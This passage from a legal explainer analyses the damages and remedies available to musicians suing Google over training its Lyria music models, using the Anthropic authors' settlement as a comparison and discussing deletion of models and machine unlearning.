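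Late registration also permanently limits what the musicians can recover. Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, owners can't collect statutory damages or attorneys' fees for infringement that began before they registered, unless they registered within three months of publication. Statutory damages fall within a fixed range and don't require proof of loss. Without statutory damages, most independent musicians would have little reason to sue over copying, and few lawyers would take the case.

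Loevy & Loevy could make this worse by alleging that Google stored its copies from the first Lyria and reused them for Lyria 2 and Lyria 3. Courts often treat repeated copying of the same kind as one infringement that began with the first copy. A musician who registered a song after Google built the first Lyria could then be too late for statutory damages, even if Google later trained Lyria 3 on it.

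Unregistered musicians may do better in a settlement than at trial. In *Reed Elsevier v. Muchnick* (2010), freelance writers settled a class action that covered many unregistered articles. The Supreme Court held that the registration rule doesn't limit a court's power to hear a case, so the missing registrations didn't prevent a judge from considering the settlement.

### What each claim is worth

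| Claim | Award | Counted by | Does it depend on early registration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | $750 to $30,000; up to $150,000 if willful; as little as $200 if innocent | Work | Yes |
| Removed or false ownership labels | $2,500 to $25,000 | Violation | No |
| Bypassed access controls | $200 to $2,500 | Act | No |
| Voiceprints | $1,000 if negligent; $5,000 if intentional or reckless | Violation | No |

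The Burjeks' album "This Road" shows how much the counting matters. They registered it on February 8, 2023 and released its ten songs that May. Google could hardly have copied the album before they registered it, so they should be able to claim statutory damages if they prove infringement.

| | One work | Ten works |
|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum | $750 | $7,500 |
| Maximum without willfulness | $30,000 | $300,000 |
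| Maximum if willful | $150,000 | $1.5 million |

The Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and courts disagree about whether that includes an album. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York allowed only one award per album, and the Fifth Circuit did the same in a Texas case, *UMG v. Grande* (2024). But the Seventh Circuit, whose rule binds Harjani, asks whether each part has independent economic value. It adopted that test in *Sullivan v. Flora* (2019), a dispute over 33 illustrations that an artist had registered as two collections.

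Listeners can stream a single Burjek song, and an advertiser could license one without the rest of the album. Ten awards therefore look more likely in Chicago than in New York, especially if the Burjeks can produce streaming figures or licenses for individual songs. The single registration doesn't necessarily limit them to one award. They would still get only one award for each work, however many Lyria models Google trained on it.

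A jury has a lot of freedom within the range. In *Cox*, the jury awarded about $99,800 for each of 10,017 works, but higher courts later threw out the verdict. A jury that thought Google had acted reasonably could choose the minimum.

Directrix's "The Whale Album" has eight songs and came out in March 2023. The band missed the June 2023 deadline to register it and keep its full rights, so it can't get statutory damages for copying that began before it registers. It would have to prove what it lost or claim the profits Google made from the songs. If a fair training fee were $10 a song, the loss would be $80.

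Claiming Google's profits wouldn't help much. The Seventh Circuit doesn't let copyright owners rely on a company's total revenue, which for Alphabet exceeds $400 billion a year. In *Taylor v. Meirick* (1983), Judge Richard Posner wrote that if General Motors put someone's copyrighted work in a sales brochure, the owner couldn't simply produce the company's tax return to prove its profits. Directrix would have to start with revenue connected to Lyria, and Google could then show how little of it came from eight songs among millions.

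The band could win much more under the DMCA. At one violation per song, the claim about removed labels would be worth $20,000 to $200,000. Even the minimum is more than the Burjeks would get for ten registered works at the usual minimum for copyright infringement. But the band would have to prove what Google knew and intended. The claim about access controls would add $1,600 to $20,000, at one act per song, but is even harder to prove.

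If the voiceprint claim succeeds, the seven Illinois plaintiffs would receive a total of $7,000 for negligence, or $35,000 for intentional or reckless conduct, assuming one violation each. Until Illinois changed the law in 2024, a company could owe damages each time it collected the same person's data. Repeated collection by the same method now counts as a single violation, though courts have disagreed about whether the change applies to earlier conduct.

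### What Anthropic paid, and why

Anthropic's $1.5 billion deal with authors and publishers is the largest copyright class settlement on record. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave it final approval on July 20, 2026. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that she overruled all 53 objections. Owners of only 1,802 works, about 0.4% of the total, opted out.

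The settlement covers 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each. Owners had claimed 440,490 of them by April, Silicon Canals reports. Anthropic is paying in four installments that end in September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes the novelist Courtney Milan's estimate that $3,127 per claimed work will remain after legal fees and other costs. The two figures are close because dividing the money among fewer works roughly offsets those costs. Authors often have to split the payment with their publishers.

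By the time Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, only the claims over its library of pirated books remained. Because the court had certified a class, those claims could have cost Anthropic far more at trial. Associated Press (2026) is therefore slightly misleading when it describes the settlement as payment for using pirated books to train Claude.

At that rate, the Burjeks would get about $3,100 if "This Road" is one work and $31,000 if it is ten. A million registered songs would cost Google about $3.1 billion, or less than 1% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Mell and Directrix would probably get nothing, because the settlement included only books that their owners had registered in time. That requirement is a large part of why a class of seven million pirated copies shrank to fewer than half a million works.

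The Anthropic settlement is a reasonable guide to what a registered work might be worth once a class has a strong claim and a list of works, but a poor guide to whether Google will have to pay. Unlike Google, Anthropic got its books from pirates and had no license to argue about. Even for the authors, Martínez-Olguín wrote, "success at trial was not assured" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic settles with authors and publishers for $1.5B in landmark copyright case*, 2026).

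The musicians could do better than the authors by claiming damages for the training itself, if Harjani rejects both Google's license and fair use defenses. But Google does not face a certified class yet.

### Could a court make Google delete Lyria?

Besides money, the musicians ask for an order that would stop Google from copying, keeping or training on class members' music without permission. They also want Google to destroy its datasets, cached copies and training checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model. If nothing less would end the infringement, they want Google to change or delete the models' parameters.

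Even if the musicians prove infringement, the judge could refuse an injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff must show an injury that money can't repair, and the judge must weigh the hardship to both sides and the public interest. Google would argue that money can repair the loss of a license fee. The musicians' best answer is that, without an injunction, Google could keep reusing their songs in every new model.

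The request to destroy the dataset is more ordinary. The Copyright Act lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles "by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. Stored recordings fit that description well, as do tokens and latents that a decoder can turn back into audio. The model's parameters fit it only if someone can get the model to reproduce a protected song.

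No American court is known to have ordered a company to delete a trained model in a copyright case. The closest order came from the Munich court, which told Suno to stop storing GEMA's songs as parameters, but that order isn't final. In a 2022 American privacy case, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to a federal court order requiring it to destroy any models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In settlements, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files but not Claude, and Udio agreed to rebuild its generator.

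Removing only the plaintiffs' songs would be less drastic but technically difficult. Each training step slightly changes a huge number of parameters, so an engineer couldn't remove "This Road" by cutting out one part of the model. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the album, which is expensive. Google could make future removals cheaper by training separate parts of a system on separate groups of songs and retraining only the affected part.

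Another approach, machine unlearning, takes less computing. Engineers run the songs through the finished model again and adjust its parameters in the opposite direction from training, so that it gets worse at predicting them. At the same time, they continue training it on other music so that it doesn't get worse at everything else. In 2023, the Microsoft researchers Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich used a related method to make a language model seem to forget Harry Potter after about an hour of extra training on one chip. Other researchers later extracted some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

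It would be harder to verify that a model had unlearned a little-known album than that it had unlearned Harry Potter. One obscure song has little effect on the model even before unlearning, so a test that found no trace of it afterwards would be very weak evidence that the unlearning had worked. If the model hasn't memorized a song, unlearning it might make almost no difference to anyone.

An order about future training would probably help the musicians more. Google replaces its models quickly, and Lyria 3 will be old by the time any judge issues a final judgment. Google could fingerprint the class members' recordings and exclude matches from its next training set, using technology it already runs for Content ID.

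That order would also need to deal with songs Lyria has generated. ProducerAI's terms let Google use customers' creations "to improve and develop" its products, including its AI. If Google trains a new model on Lyria 3's songs, the new model could pick up what Lyria 3 learned from the musicians' recordings, even if Google never copies them again.
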